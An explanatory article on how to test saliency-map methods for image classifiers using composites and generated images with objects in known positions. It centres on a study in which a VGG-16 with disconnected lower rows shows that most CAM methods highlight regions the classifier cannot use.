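# Testing image explanations with objects in known places: CutMix composites and generated scenes

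## Heatmap explanations and why testing them needs objects in known places

An image classifier is a neural network that gives a picture a score for each of a fixed set of classes. Much of the research on explaining these scores uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, such as tabby cats and ping-pong balls. Explanation methods try to show the reasons for a prediction with a heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, which is laid over the picture and gives every pixel a number for its importance to the prediction. Checking those numbers is hard because nobody knows in advance which pixels the classifier used. One way to test a heatmap is to build pictures with objects in known positions, ensure that only some of those positions can affect the classifier, and measure where the heatmap assigns importance.

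### From photograph to heatmap

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced what became one of the most popular explanation methods, using a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat as its example. For each class, the network computes a raw score called the logit, and a last step turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Explanations usually start from the logit, because the probability of "tiger cat" also changes whenever the logit for "boxer" does. The same photograph therefore has a separate heatmap for each class. If the classifier relies on the cat itself to recognise "tiger cat", the heatmap for that class should highlight the cat and not the dog.

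The convolutional layers sit between the pixels and the logit. Each layer has many filters, small pattern detectors that slide across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called an activation map, with high values where it found its pattern. One filter might respond to stripes, another to floppy ears. In VGG-16, a standard network of the time, the activation maps in the last convolutional layer are 14 by 14 cells for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels.

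CAM methods (the letters stand for class activation mapping) build the heatmap out of these grids:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $A^k$ is the activation map of filter $k$, and $w_k^c$ is a weight for how much that filter matters to class $c$. ReLU, the rectifier, replaces negative numbers with zero, because negative cells probably belong to some other class, such as the dog when the question is about the cat. Software then enlarges the small grid to the size of the photograph. Members of the family differ mostly in how they get the weights. Grad-CAM uses

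$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

where $y^c$ is the logit and $Z$ is the number of cells. The derivative is the rate at which the logit would rise if the response in cell $(i,j)$ rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages that rate over the whole map.

Averaging the gradients discards their locations. Suppose a map has four cells, with a gradient of 0.8 in the first and zero in the other three. The weight is 0.2, and Grad-CAM multiplies all four cells by it, including the three where a small change would not affect the logit. If the filter responds strongly in one of those three, that cell can appear bright in the heatmap. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) say the averaging assumes in advance that a filter matters equally everywhere, which they consider defensible when the object fills the frame but questionable when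 it does not.

Explanation methods are generally based on either gradients or perturbations. Gradient-based methods compute how sensitive the class score is to small changes in the pixels or activations. Perturbation-based methods alter parts of the image, for instance by covering one patch at a time, and record how much the score changes. Some methods in the CAM family use gradients, while others set their weights by masking the image or removing a filter.

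### Faithful or merely convincing

A heatmap can look convincing without showing what the model relied on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) is about language software, but its terms also apply to images. It separates plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a faithful heatmap as one that marks all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

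The difference between a correct heatmap and one that looks right to a person is clearest when the classifier has learned to rely on an irrelevant feature. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, imagine a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A classifier trained on them will rely on the cross. A heatmap centred on the cross would look like a bad explanation to a doctor, but it would be correct because it shows what the classifier used. It would also be useful, since people often consult heatmaps to catch this sort of shortcut.

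### The pointing game and the trouble with context

One of the most common tests compares heatmaps with what people expect. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, called it the pointing game. The tester picks a class of object that the photograph contains and finds the highest point of the heatmap for that class. The method scores a hit if the point lies on an object that human annotators marked as that class, and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the proportion of hits, averaged over the classes. Zhang and colleagues allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object so that a coarse heatmap would not score a miss when its highest point fell just outside the object.

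Ordinary photographs make this game easier because photographers put things in the middle. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard photograph set, always pointing at the centre of the picture scores 69.5%. One of the methods in the comparison, run on a small network, scored 68.1%. On COCO, which has more crowded scenes, pointing at the centre scores only 27.7%, and the best method scored 53.8%.

Better photographs would not fix a deeper problem, which is that a heatmap can count as a miss even when it accurately shows what the classifier used. Two misses shown by Zhang and colleagues may be examples. The heatmap for "sink" peaked on the faucet, and the heatmap for "skis" peaked on the ski poles. Sinks and faucets often appear together, so a classifier can easily learn to use one as a sign of the other. If it did, the heatmap was accurate and any fault lay with the classifier.

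Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, illustrate the general argument with a classifier that detects baseball bats. People expect it to use the bat, but suppose it actually relies on the hitter and the glove. A faithful heatmap will then highlight the hitter and the glove and fail the pointing game, while an incorrect heatmap that highlights the bat will pass. The result therefore depends on both whether the explanation is correct and whether the classifier works as people hoped. High accuracy on new photographs does not separate the two either, because the hitter and the glove will usually be in those photographs too.

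Real models also rely on the objects and scenery around a target. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) describes a tennis-racket detector trained on COCO that was right 86.6% of the time when the photograph also contained a person and 41.2% of the time when it did not. Removing the people but leaving the racket changed the prediction in 63% of the photographs that had both. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports a similar problem with scenery in CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. Railway tracks lead CLIP to predict "locomotive" or "bullet train" even when the labelled object is unrelated.

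*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) measured how much three networks relied on parts of a photograph outside the object. The networks process a photograph as 196 square patches. Kang and colleagues removed the patches one at a time, recorded the loss of confidence, and divided the largest loss from a patch outside the object's box by the largest loss from a patch inside it. Over the ImageNet photographs that all three networks classified correctly, the ratio averaged between 0.35 and 0.68, so the object usually mattered most. The ratio ran from 3.2 to 4.8 for ping-pong balls and from 3.1 to 3.8 for hockey pucks. These ratios are high partly because the objects are small. If a ball fills a single patch, the loss from that patch is compared with the largest loss from 195 others. But when Kang and colleagues examined the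 photographs with high ratios, they found that in sports scenes the networks tended to focus on the person.

In many photographs, a box around the object is a fair guess at what the classifier used, but in some it is a bad one, and the tester cannot tell which. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that if a bird species appears only in front of trees, the bird's outline cannot serve as the correct answer, because the classifier may also be using the trees.

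In one study of brain scans, heatmaps got better at locating tumours, but there was no consistent evidence that they described the classifier any better. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain-tumour classifier with and without an extra objective that keeps Grad-CAM heatmaps consistent when the scan is flipped or cropped. The objective raised pointing-game accuracy from 27.2% to 36.0%. Of three perturbation-based measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed at 0.57, and neither change was larger than the variation between patient splits.

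*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compares 15 explanation methods on nine measures. Three of the older methods, Deconvolution, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, scored 0.785, 0.837 and 0.909 on the pointing game with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, but their faithfulness correlation was almost zero. The tester computes this correlation by blanking out random sets of pixels and checking whether the classifier's score falls more for sets with higher importance in the heatmap.

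The zero alone is weak evidence, because the best method in the comparison reached only 0.207. Kavak and Wachinger provide stronger evidence by comparing the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a randomly chosen wrong class on the same photograph, using a similarity scale on which 1 means identical. Deconvolution scored 0.9999, Guided Backprop 0.98 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.86, while the best method scored 0.40. A heatmap that barely changes when the class changes cannot explain much about why the classifier chose that class. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that these methods behave like edge and foreground detectors. The strongest contours in a photograph of one pet presumably belong to the pet, so highlighting them is enough to succeed at the pointing game.

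Perturbation measures don't need annotated objects, but blanking out pixels produces pictures unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop because of the blank rather than the loss of what it covers. Some of these measures are also easy to fool. The popular Average Drop measure dims the picture according to the heatmap and records how much confidence the classifier loses. Domeniconi and colleagues tested it on a heatmap with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels, and the result was comparable to that of real methods.

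### CutMix and generated images

The other option is to stop relying on photographs as they come and to build the picture. The simplest tool for the job began as a training technique. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, wanted classifiers that learn from the whole of an object and not just its most distinctive part, so they replaced a rectangle of one training image with the same rectangle of another and mixed the labels to match:

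$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M)\odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)\, y_B$$

The mask $M$ is a grid the size of the picture, with 0 inside the rectangle and 1 everywhere else, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The result shows image $B$ inside the rectangle and image $A$ outside it, and $\lambda$ is the share of the area that comes from $A$. CutMix picks $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 1 and places the rectangle at random. The rectangle is $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times as wide and as high as the picture, so its share of the area is $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and a picture 224 pixels across, a patch about 142 pixels square from a cat image replaces part of a dog image, and the label becomes 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat. Training ResNet-50 this way cut its error rate on ImageNet from 23.68% to 21.40%.

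Yun and colleagues also drew a heatmap for each breed on a composite of a Saint Bernard and a miniature poodle. They assumed the heatmaps were accurate and used them to argue that the classifier could find both dogs. A test of explanations instead uses the objects' known positions to check whether the heatmaps are accurate.

Testing an explanation uses the same cut-and-paste operation as CutMix training, but the classifier has already finished training and learns nothing from the composite. The tester chooses which class's logit to explain, so the mixed label isn't needed. The tester does keep the mask, which CutMix no longer needs once the image is made, because it records which pixels came from which photograph. The rectangle also doesn't have to be random. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built the STACK-MIX set in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* by joining strips of fixed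 height from two photographs of the same kind of animal. The visible seam between the parts matters more than it did in training, because a classifier that never trained on composites may respond to an edge that no ordinary photograph contains.

Generative image models, which learn from a large collection of pictures to produce new ones, can avoid the seam. Many current models start from random noise and turn it into an image step by step, and text-to-image models guide this process with a written description. A tester can ask for one animal on top of another and get a single scene with continuous light and background. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made their second set, STACK-GEN, this way with DALL·E 3. However, the tester no longer has a mask. The description specifies only roughly where things should go, so someone has to check where they went.

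### What a test needs

However the images are made, this kind of test has three parts. The first is a set of images in which the tester knows where each object is.

The second part is a reason to believe that the classifier can use some of those positions and not others. The pointing game on ordinary photographs lacks this part. Pasting alone does not provide it, because a classifier can use a pasted animal's surroundings as evidence, just as it uses the hitter and the glove. Something about the network or its training has to rule that out. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) raises the same concern about tests on tables of data, because some define the correct explanation without reference to the model, which may behave differently.

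The third part is a score that measures how much of each heatmap falls where it should, or where it should not. Pointing at the centre scored 69.5%, which is a good reason to work out what an uninformative heatmap would score before scoring any real method.

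## A complete example: heatmaps tested on images partly hidden from the classifier

STACK-MIX and STACK-GEN come from a study with all three parts of such a test. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a classifier whose scores cannot depend on roughly the bottom quarter of a picture, put an animal in that area, and measured how much of each heatmap fell on it. Seven of the eight CAM methods tested highlighted the area to some extent. The paper won a best-paper award at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference, according to CAIDAS (2024), the University of Würzburg research centre where two of the authors work.

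### Cutting the lower rows off from the score

The classifier is a variant of VGG-16, which has five blocks of convolutional layers followed by three dense layers. Each output of a dense layer is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs, so the first dense layer has a separate weight for every cell of every activation map. Between blocks, a step called max pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 square, which halves the height and width of the maps. After four of these steps, the maps in the last block are 14 by 14.

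The standard VGG-16 has a final pooling layer after its fifth block. Taimeskhanov and colleagues removed it, so the first dense layer received 256 maps of 14 by 14 cells. With these larger maps, they could disconnect some rows without reducing the network's accuracy too much.

They then set the weights for the bottom nine of the 14 rows to zero and kept them at zero throughout training. Each of the layer's 4,096 outputs has 256 × 14 × 14 = 50,176 weights, of which 32,256 are now zero. The convolutional layers reach the class scores only through this layer, so whatever the filters find in those nine rows cannot affect those scores, a barrier the paper describes as a wall.

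The filters still process the hidden bottom part of each image, and they respond to an ear there just as they do to an ear at the top. The test depends on these responses. Painting the bottom of every image black would also stop the classifier from using that part, but the activation maps would then contain little there for a faulty heatmap to highlight.

The masked network predicted the correct ImageNet class 66.5% of the time, and the correct class was among its five highest scores 87.0% of the time. An unmasked network with the same design reached 71.5% and 90.4%. One figure caption in the paper swaps the two networks, but the main text gives the accuracies as above, and so does *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, a short version by Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau for the 2025 IJCAI conference. The unmasked accuracies also closely match the 71.592% and 90.382%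 that the software library PyTorch lists for its standard VGG-16.

The loss of five percentage points is small for a network that cannot use a quarter of the picture. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the loss is small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre. The masked network is still a reasonable classifier, so bad heatmaps are harder to blame on a broken model.

### Where the dead zone begins

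Nine rows out of 14 are 64% of the map, but the dead zone covers only 24% of the picture. The difference comes from the receptive field, which is the region of the picture that can affect one cell of an activation map. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its size:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

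Here $k_l$ is the width of the window that layer $l$ applies to its input, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of cells its window moves at each step. The product of the earlier strides is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells at that depth. Every convolutional layer in VGG-16 has a window three cells wide, so it adds two cells to the field, and each pooling step adds one. Each added cell widens the field by more pixels in deeper layers.

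| Block | Convolutional layers | Pixels between neighbouring cells | Pixels added by the convolutions | Pixels added by the pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 24 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 48 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 96 | none |

The additions come to 195, so each cell in the last set of maps depends on a square 196 pixels wide. For cells near the edge, part of that square lies outside the picture, where the network fills in zeros. The squares for the top row of cells start 90 pixels above the picture and end at pixel row 106, counting from 1 at the top. The squares for each further row of cells end 16 pixels lower, so those for the five connected rows end at pixel rows 106, 122, 138, 154 and 170.

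The fifth row is the lowest one still connected to the class scores. Its centre is near pixel row 72, and it reaches about 98 pixels further down. This leaves pixel rows 171 to 224 as a dead zone of 54 rows, where changing every pixel would leave all 1,000 logits unchanged.

Only a large cut produces a dead zone. If the bottom five rows of cells had been disconnected instead of nine, the ninth row from the top would have reached past the bottom of the picture, and every pixel could have affected the score. DiFull, another disconnected test, avoids this overlap by running each region through the convolutional layers separately.

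Because of the overlap, pixel rows 81 to 170 can also influence the classifier's score through the connected cells above them, even though these rows lie under disconnected cells. A bright spot there might therefore be right or wrong. Any brightness below row 170 is an error, so the study evaluates the heatmaps only in that part of the image.

### Two animals of the same kind

For STACK-MIX, Taimeskhanov and colleagues randomly picked 100 of ImageNet's first 398 classes, which are all animals, and made one composite for each. The top 170 pixel rows come from one photograph of the class, and the bottom 54 come from the bottom of another. Both photographs are from ImageNet's validation set, which the classifier did not train on. The researchers then checked the composites by eye.

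The seam runs exactly along the edge of the dead zone, so the classifier gives the composite the same scores it would give the first photograph alone. The seam can still affect a heatmap, because filters in the disconnected rows may respond to the sharp edge. The composites also look unrealistic, so the researchers made a second set.

For STACK-GEN, the researchers used the same 100 classes and gave ChatGPT prompts of the form "A photo of {animal name} stacked on top of {same animal name}". ChatGPT expanded each prompt, and DALL·E 3 generated a picture from the result. The researchers then cropped each picture to a square, cutting away background so that one animal lay mostly in the dead zone and the other above it.

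The lower animal only has to be mostly below row 170. If its head sticks out above that row, the classifier can use the head, but the head doesn't count toward the score. The network's weights determine which pixels the classifier can't use, whatever the picture shows. The animals only have to give the filters something to respond to in both places.

Using the same class twice makes the test harder to pass by accident. Suppose the upper animal were a tabby cat and the lower one a lizard. Filters that matter for "tabby cat" might respond to stripes or whiskers, and would probably respond only weakly to the lizard. The heatmap would then be dark at the bottom even if the explanation method could not detect which part of the image the classifier used. With a second tabby in the dead zone, the same filters respond to both cats, so a method must take the network's connections into account to distinguish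 them.

It also reproduces the kind of error users would be unlikely to notice, because a heatmap for "tabby cat" that highlights two tabby cats looks sensible.

### Scores for eight methods

The researchers produced a heatmap for whichever class the masked network predicted, and scored it with

$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{171:224,:}\rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the heatmap after enlargement to 224 by 224 pixels. The double bars stand for the $\ell^2$ norm: square every value, add the squares, and take the square root. The top of the fraction covers only the dead zone, and the bottom covers the whole heatmap. A heatmap with nothing in the dead zone scores 0, and one with everything there scores 1.

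Because $\mu$ is computed from squared pixel values, it is not simply the dead zone's share of the total brightness. If the dead zone has a norm of 3 and the rest of the heatmap has a norm of 4, the whole heatmap has a norm of 5, and $\mu$ is 3/5, or 0.6. Squaring also gives a few very bright pixels more influence than many faint pixels with the same total brightness.

The table gives $\mu$ multiplied by 100, so lower is better. The figures after the ± signs are presumably standard deviations across images.

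| Method | How it weights the activation maps | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient over the map | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of the positive gradients, rescaled with higher derivatives | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting cells more where the filter responds strongly | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Score-CAM | Class score after using the map to mask the picture | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
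| Opti-CAM | Search for the weights whose heatmap, used as a mask, gives the highest class score | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| Ablation-CAM | Relative drop in the class score after removing the map | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern shared by the maps, ignoring the class | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for each cell | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

A heatmap with the same value everywhere would score about 49, so most of the methods concentrated on the part that the classifier could use. Only HiResCAM reached the correct score of 0. The eight methods ranked in the same order on both sets, so the seam in STACK-MIX probably doesn't explain much of the result.

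Small differences in the table mean little. Grad-CAM is only 1.7 points above Ablation-CAM on STACK-MIX, and with 100 images and a standard deviation of 13.4, its average is uncertain by about 1.3 points in either direction. The large standard deviation also means that Grad-CAM did much better on some pictures than on others. An uncertainty of about 1.3 points is far too small to explain Eigen-CAM's poor result. Eigen-CAM ignores everything after the convolutional layers, so the wall doesn't affect how it combines the maps.

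Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM passes an earlier sanity check, in which the tester randomises a network's parameters and checks whether the heatmap changes. A heatmap can depend on the parameters and still be wrong about where the evidence is.

### Should the dead zone get exactly zero?

The test assumes that a pixel with no effect should get no importance. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) discusses a formal version called sensitivity. If changing feature $j$ never changes the model's output, whatever the other features are, the explanation must give feature $j$ a value of zero for every input. Pixels in the dead zone meet that condition exactly.

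Taimeskhanov and Garreau nevertheless argue against treating sensitivity as a general axiom. They combine it with two other common requirements. Completeness requires the importance values to add up to the change in output from some baseline input, and linearity requires the explanation of a sum of models to equal the sum of their explanations. They prove that if a method meets all three requirements, and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the explanation, then for smooth models the method stays close to multiplying each input by its gradient. How close depends on how strongly the model curves. Multiplying inputs by gradients has known problems, including a tendency to act like an edge detector.

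Their alternative keeps only linearity. In their two-feature example, the importance of feature 1 is the model's average output when feature 1 keeps its value and feature 2 varies over its whole range. If the model ignores feature 1, this average is the same for every value of feature 1, but it is usually not zero. So two of the three researchers behind the dead-zone test later proposed a framework in which an unused feature can have nonzero importance.

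This is a serious objection to requiring sensitivity of every kind of explanation, but it is a weak defense of Grad-CAM. People read a bright area of a heatmap as a part of the picture that the classifier used, and under that reading the only correct value in the dead zone is zero. The bright areas in the seven failing heatmaps also follow the hidden animal's activation patterns, so a reader could not dismiss them as a constant background.

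### One weight for a whole activation map

All the failing methods give each activation map a single weight, which also applies to the rows that the dense layer cannot use.

For example, a filter might respond to striped fur, and the logit for "tabby cat" might have an average gradient of 0.28 over the 70 connected cells of the filter's map and a gradient of zero in each of the other 126. Grad-CAM averages over all 196 cells and gets a weight of 0.1. The zeros make the weight smaller, but it is still positive and applies equally to the fur in the dead zone and the fur at the top. Software usually rescales the finished heatmap to run from 0 to 1, so the smaller weight doesn't make the hidden cat any dimmer relative to the visible one.

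A more accurate weight would not solve the problem. Ablation-CAM sets a whole activation map to zero and measures how much the class score falls. This correctly measures the map's contribution, and the disconnected cells add nothing to it. The error comes when Ablation-CAM then spreads that contribution over the map according to how strongly the filter responds in each cell. Its score of 21.0 on STACK-MIX is close to Grad-CAM's.

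Opti-CAM has an additional difficulty because it searches for a combination of maps that keeps the class score high when used as a mask to dim the rest of the picture. The dead zone cannot change the class score, so the search does not directly favor masks that are dark there. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had tuned Opti-CAM for their network until it did well on the Average Drop measure, but it still had the second-worst score. Average Drop depends on the classifier's confidence, so it cannot detect this error either.

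### A lower bound for an untrained network

The researchers also proved that Grad-CAM can be expected to highlight hidden areas in a much simpler network before any training. The network takes a grey picture and has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, followed by ReLU, max pooling and a single dense layer that produces the logit for one class. The weights from the lower half of the pooled maps to the dense layer are zero. All the filter values and the remaining weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. Theorem 1 requires an even number of rows in the pooled maps and more than 20 filters. The expected Grad-CAM value at cell $(i,j)$ is then at least

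$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert \mathbf{m}\rVert_2$$

The maps measure $h$ by $w$ cells before pooling and $h'$ by $w'$ afterwards. The patch $\mathbf{m}$ is the part of the picture that the filters cover at that cell, and its norm is zero only if the patch is completely black.

For example, applying 64 filters of 5 by 5 pixels to a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in MNIST, gives maps of 24 by 24 cells, which pool down to 12 by 12. With $\tau = 1$, the three factors in front of the norm are 5.5, about 1.69 and 1/576, which multiply to about 0.016. A completely white patch has a norm of 5, so its expected value is at least 0.08.

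The formula has no term for the cell's position, so the bound is the same in the hidden half as in the visible half. This matters more than the size of the number above.

In the proof, Grad-CAM's weight for a filter is the sum of that filter's weights in the dense layer, divided by $hw$. Half of those dense-layer weights are zero and the rest are random with mean 0, so their sum also has mean 0. For a fixed set of filters, a cell's value before ReLU is the sum of the filters' responses there, each multiplied by its Grad-CAM weight, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the average afterward is positive wherever the patch isn't black.

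That average depends on the typical size of the filters' combined response. The researchers bound it with Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, which is where the 20 comes from. The bound is fairly loose. In the example, the exact expression in the proof gives about 0.033 times the norm of the patch, roughly twice the guaranteed amount. The exact expression doesn't depend on the cell's position either, so equally bright patches in the two halves have the same expected value.

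The theorem shows that Grad-CAM has no built-in mechanism for darkening cells that the dense layer ignores. This is a limited criticism of Grad-CAM, because an untrained network has learned nothing and its highlights in the visible half are just as arbitrary. Also, without ReLU, the average would be zero instead of positive.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend their focus on untrained networks by citing research in which some networks stay close to their starting weights during training. They also acknowledge that this focus is the main limitation of their analysis. The results for the trained VGG are better evidence about the heatmaps people use in practice.

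### How HiResCAM avoids the error

The method with the perfect score is older than the test. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, had already identified the averaging of gradients as a problem, and they simply left it out:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k\Big)$$

HiResCAM multiplies each cell of an activation map by that cell's gradient, so a cell with a gradient of zero adds nothing to the heatmap, even if the filter responds strongly there.

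Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM gives the correct answer for each cell in networks with a single dense layer after the convolutions. The logit in such a network is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant. The gradient for each activation is its weight, so HiResCAM's products of gradient and activation are the terms the network adds up. Before ReLU, the cells of the heatmap sum to the logit minus the constant.

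The proof does not cover the masked VGG, which has three dense layers, and Draelos and Carin say that HiResCAM has no such guarantee for networks of this type. HiResCAM still gives zero in the dead zone because every path from the bottom nine rows to the logit passes through a weight of zero. The gradient there is therefore zero, and so is anything multiplied by it. This holds for every picture and every class, so the standard deviation is also 0.0.

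HiResCAM's result was therefore certain before the experiment, and it does not measure how well the method ranks the parts that the classifier can use. A useless heatmap that always highlighted the top left corner would also score 0.

HiResCAM also leaves out too much. Its heatmap is zero in the bottom nine of its 14 rows, and those zeros remain when it is enlarged to the size of the picture. The fifth row of cells is centred near pixel row 72 and the sixth near row 88. If the software blends evenly between neighbouring rows, the heatmap fades out between those two points and is blank from row 89 down. Taimeskhanov and colleagues likewise report that HiResCAM blanks rows 89 to 224, or 61% of the picture, although the dead zone is only 24%.

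The 82 pixel rows in between can affect the score, but HiResCAM can never highlight them. The error is probably small near row 170. Araujo and colleagues explain that pixels near the edge of a receptive field have fewer paths to the cell than pixels near its centre, and so carry less weight. The error could be larger near row 95, which is only about 23 pixels below the centre of the fifth row of cells and could easily contain something important.

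The cause is a limitation of the whole CAM family. A cell in the last activation map depends on a square of the image 196 pixels wide, but the heatmap shows it as a spot about 16 pixels wide. HiResCAM correctly identifies which cells the dense layers can use, but the evidence in those cells may come from elsewhere in the picture. The score $\mu$ does not detect this mistake because it measures only brightness in the dead zone and does not penalise omissions.

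People may also prefer the less accurate heatmap. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers unlabeled Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps side by side for 250 image-class pairs, using a network for which HiResCAM is provably correct. For dogs, 53% of answers chose Grad-CAM's heatmap as more focused on the dog, and 26% chose HiResCAM's. Workers chose Grad-CAM's more often for most of the 20 classes. Its heatmaps tended to look bigger and smoother, apparently because averaging the gradients spreads the highlight over more of the object.

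### Limits of the study

The experiment used one trained network, and its method of creating a dead zone does not work on many newer networks. ResNets, for example, average each activation map to a single number before their only dense layer, so that layer has no separate weights for the lower rows that a tester could set to zero.

Even if a tester found another way to disconnect those rows, ResNet-50's receptive fields would be too large for this to hide any of the picture. Araujo and colleagues calculate that each field is 483 pixels wide, so the top row of cells alone covers every pixel in a picture of 224 by 224.

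The fault may not occur in these networks either, at least when the heatmap comes from the last convolutional layer. Every cell in a map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing, and Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical heatmaps. The single dense layer in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' Theorem 1 has a separate weight for each position, unlike a ResNet's. They justify using a single dense layer partly by saying that this design has been dominant since ResNet, but they list a ResNet-like architecture as future work.

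Each set has only 100 pictures, one for each class, and all of them show animals. That is enough to show that the error happens and to distinguish Eigen-CAM from the other methods, but not to rank methods whose scores differ by only a point or two. The researchers want to enlarge the sets and test other kinds of heatmap, and they hope the procedure will become a standard check.

The dead zone is also always at the bottom. In a STACK-MIX composite, those 54 rows come from the bottom edge of a photograph, where there may be more ground than animal. A method that favoured the centre of every picture would get a low score even if it ignored the network's connections. Training other networks with the dead zone at the top or on one side would show how much each method's score depends on the layout.

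## Making sure which regions the classifier can use

The masked VGG network could not use the bottom of a picture because its weights for that area were zero. Most tests with placed objects have weaker grounds for saying which regions the classifier uses. Some assume that each object supports only its own class. Others train the classifier on pictures in which only certain objects predict the label, then check that it learned this rule. Knowing where an object is does not show that the classifier used it, so a heatmap test can be no more reliable than the reason for believing it did.

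### Assuming that each photograph supports only its own class

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, introduced a test now called the Grid Pointing Game. The tester joins photographs of different classes into a grid, with no class appearing twice, and makes a heatmap for each class in turn. The localisation score is the share of positive importance that falls in the matching cell:

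$$\text{score} = \frac{P_c}{P_1 + P_2 + \cdots + P_{n^2}}$$

Here $P_k$ is the sum of the heatmap's positive values in cell $k$, $c$ is the cell with the class being explained, and $n$ is the number of cells along each side. If a heatmap for "tabby cat" has 60 units of importance in the cat's cell and 40 in the other three combined, it scores 0.6. The uniform baseline is $1/n^2$, or 0.25 for a 2 by 2 grid.

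The formula is undefined when a heatmap has no positive values. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, give such a heatmap a score of 0. *DAVE* (2026), which uses the game on newer networks called vision transformers, leaves it out of the average. Leaving these heatmaps out inflates the average score of a method that often finds no positive evidence.

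The ordinary pointing game can mark a heatmap wrong for highlighting things that appear alongside the target object. The grid avoids this because each cell holds a whole photograph, so a heatmap for a baseball bat still counts as correct if it highlights the hitter or the glove in the same photograph. The grid also doesn't require anyone to draw boxes around objects.

The game assumes that only the matching cell supports its class. Böhle and colleagues chose the images with the highest scores for their own class, because a heatmap can be expected to pick out a photograph only if the classifier recognises that photograph on its own. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the classifier, when given each one alone, assigned to the right class with a confidence of at least 0.99. They reasoned that such a photograph should contain little evidence for any other class.

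High confidence does not guarantee this, because confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a photograph of one dog breed gets a logit of 20 for that breed, 15 for a similar breed, and far less for every other class. The confidence is $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or 0.993, so the photograph qualifies, but it may contain plenty of evidence for the second breed.

Rao and colleagues show a grid where this kind of overlap matters, with two dog breeds in opposite corners. The classifier recognises each dog correctly when given its photograph alone, but in the grid the dog at the bottom right also affects the logit for the breed at the top left. This is possible because the convolutional layers process the whole grid and the network then averages over all positions to get one logit per class. If we cover small patches and record how that logit changes, the resulting heatmap highlights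 both dogs. The Grid Pointing Game counts highlighting the second dog as an error, although the heatmap may be correct.

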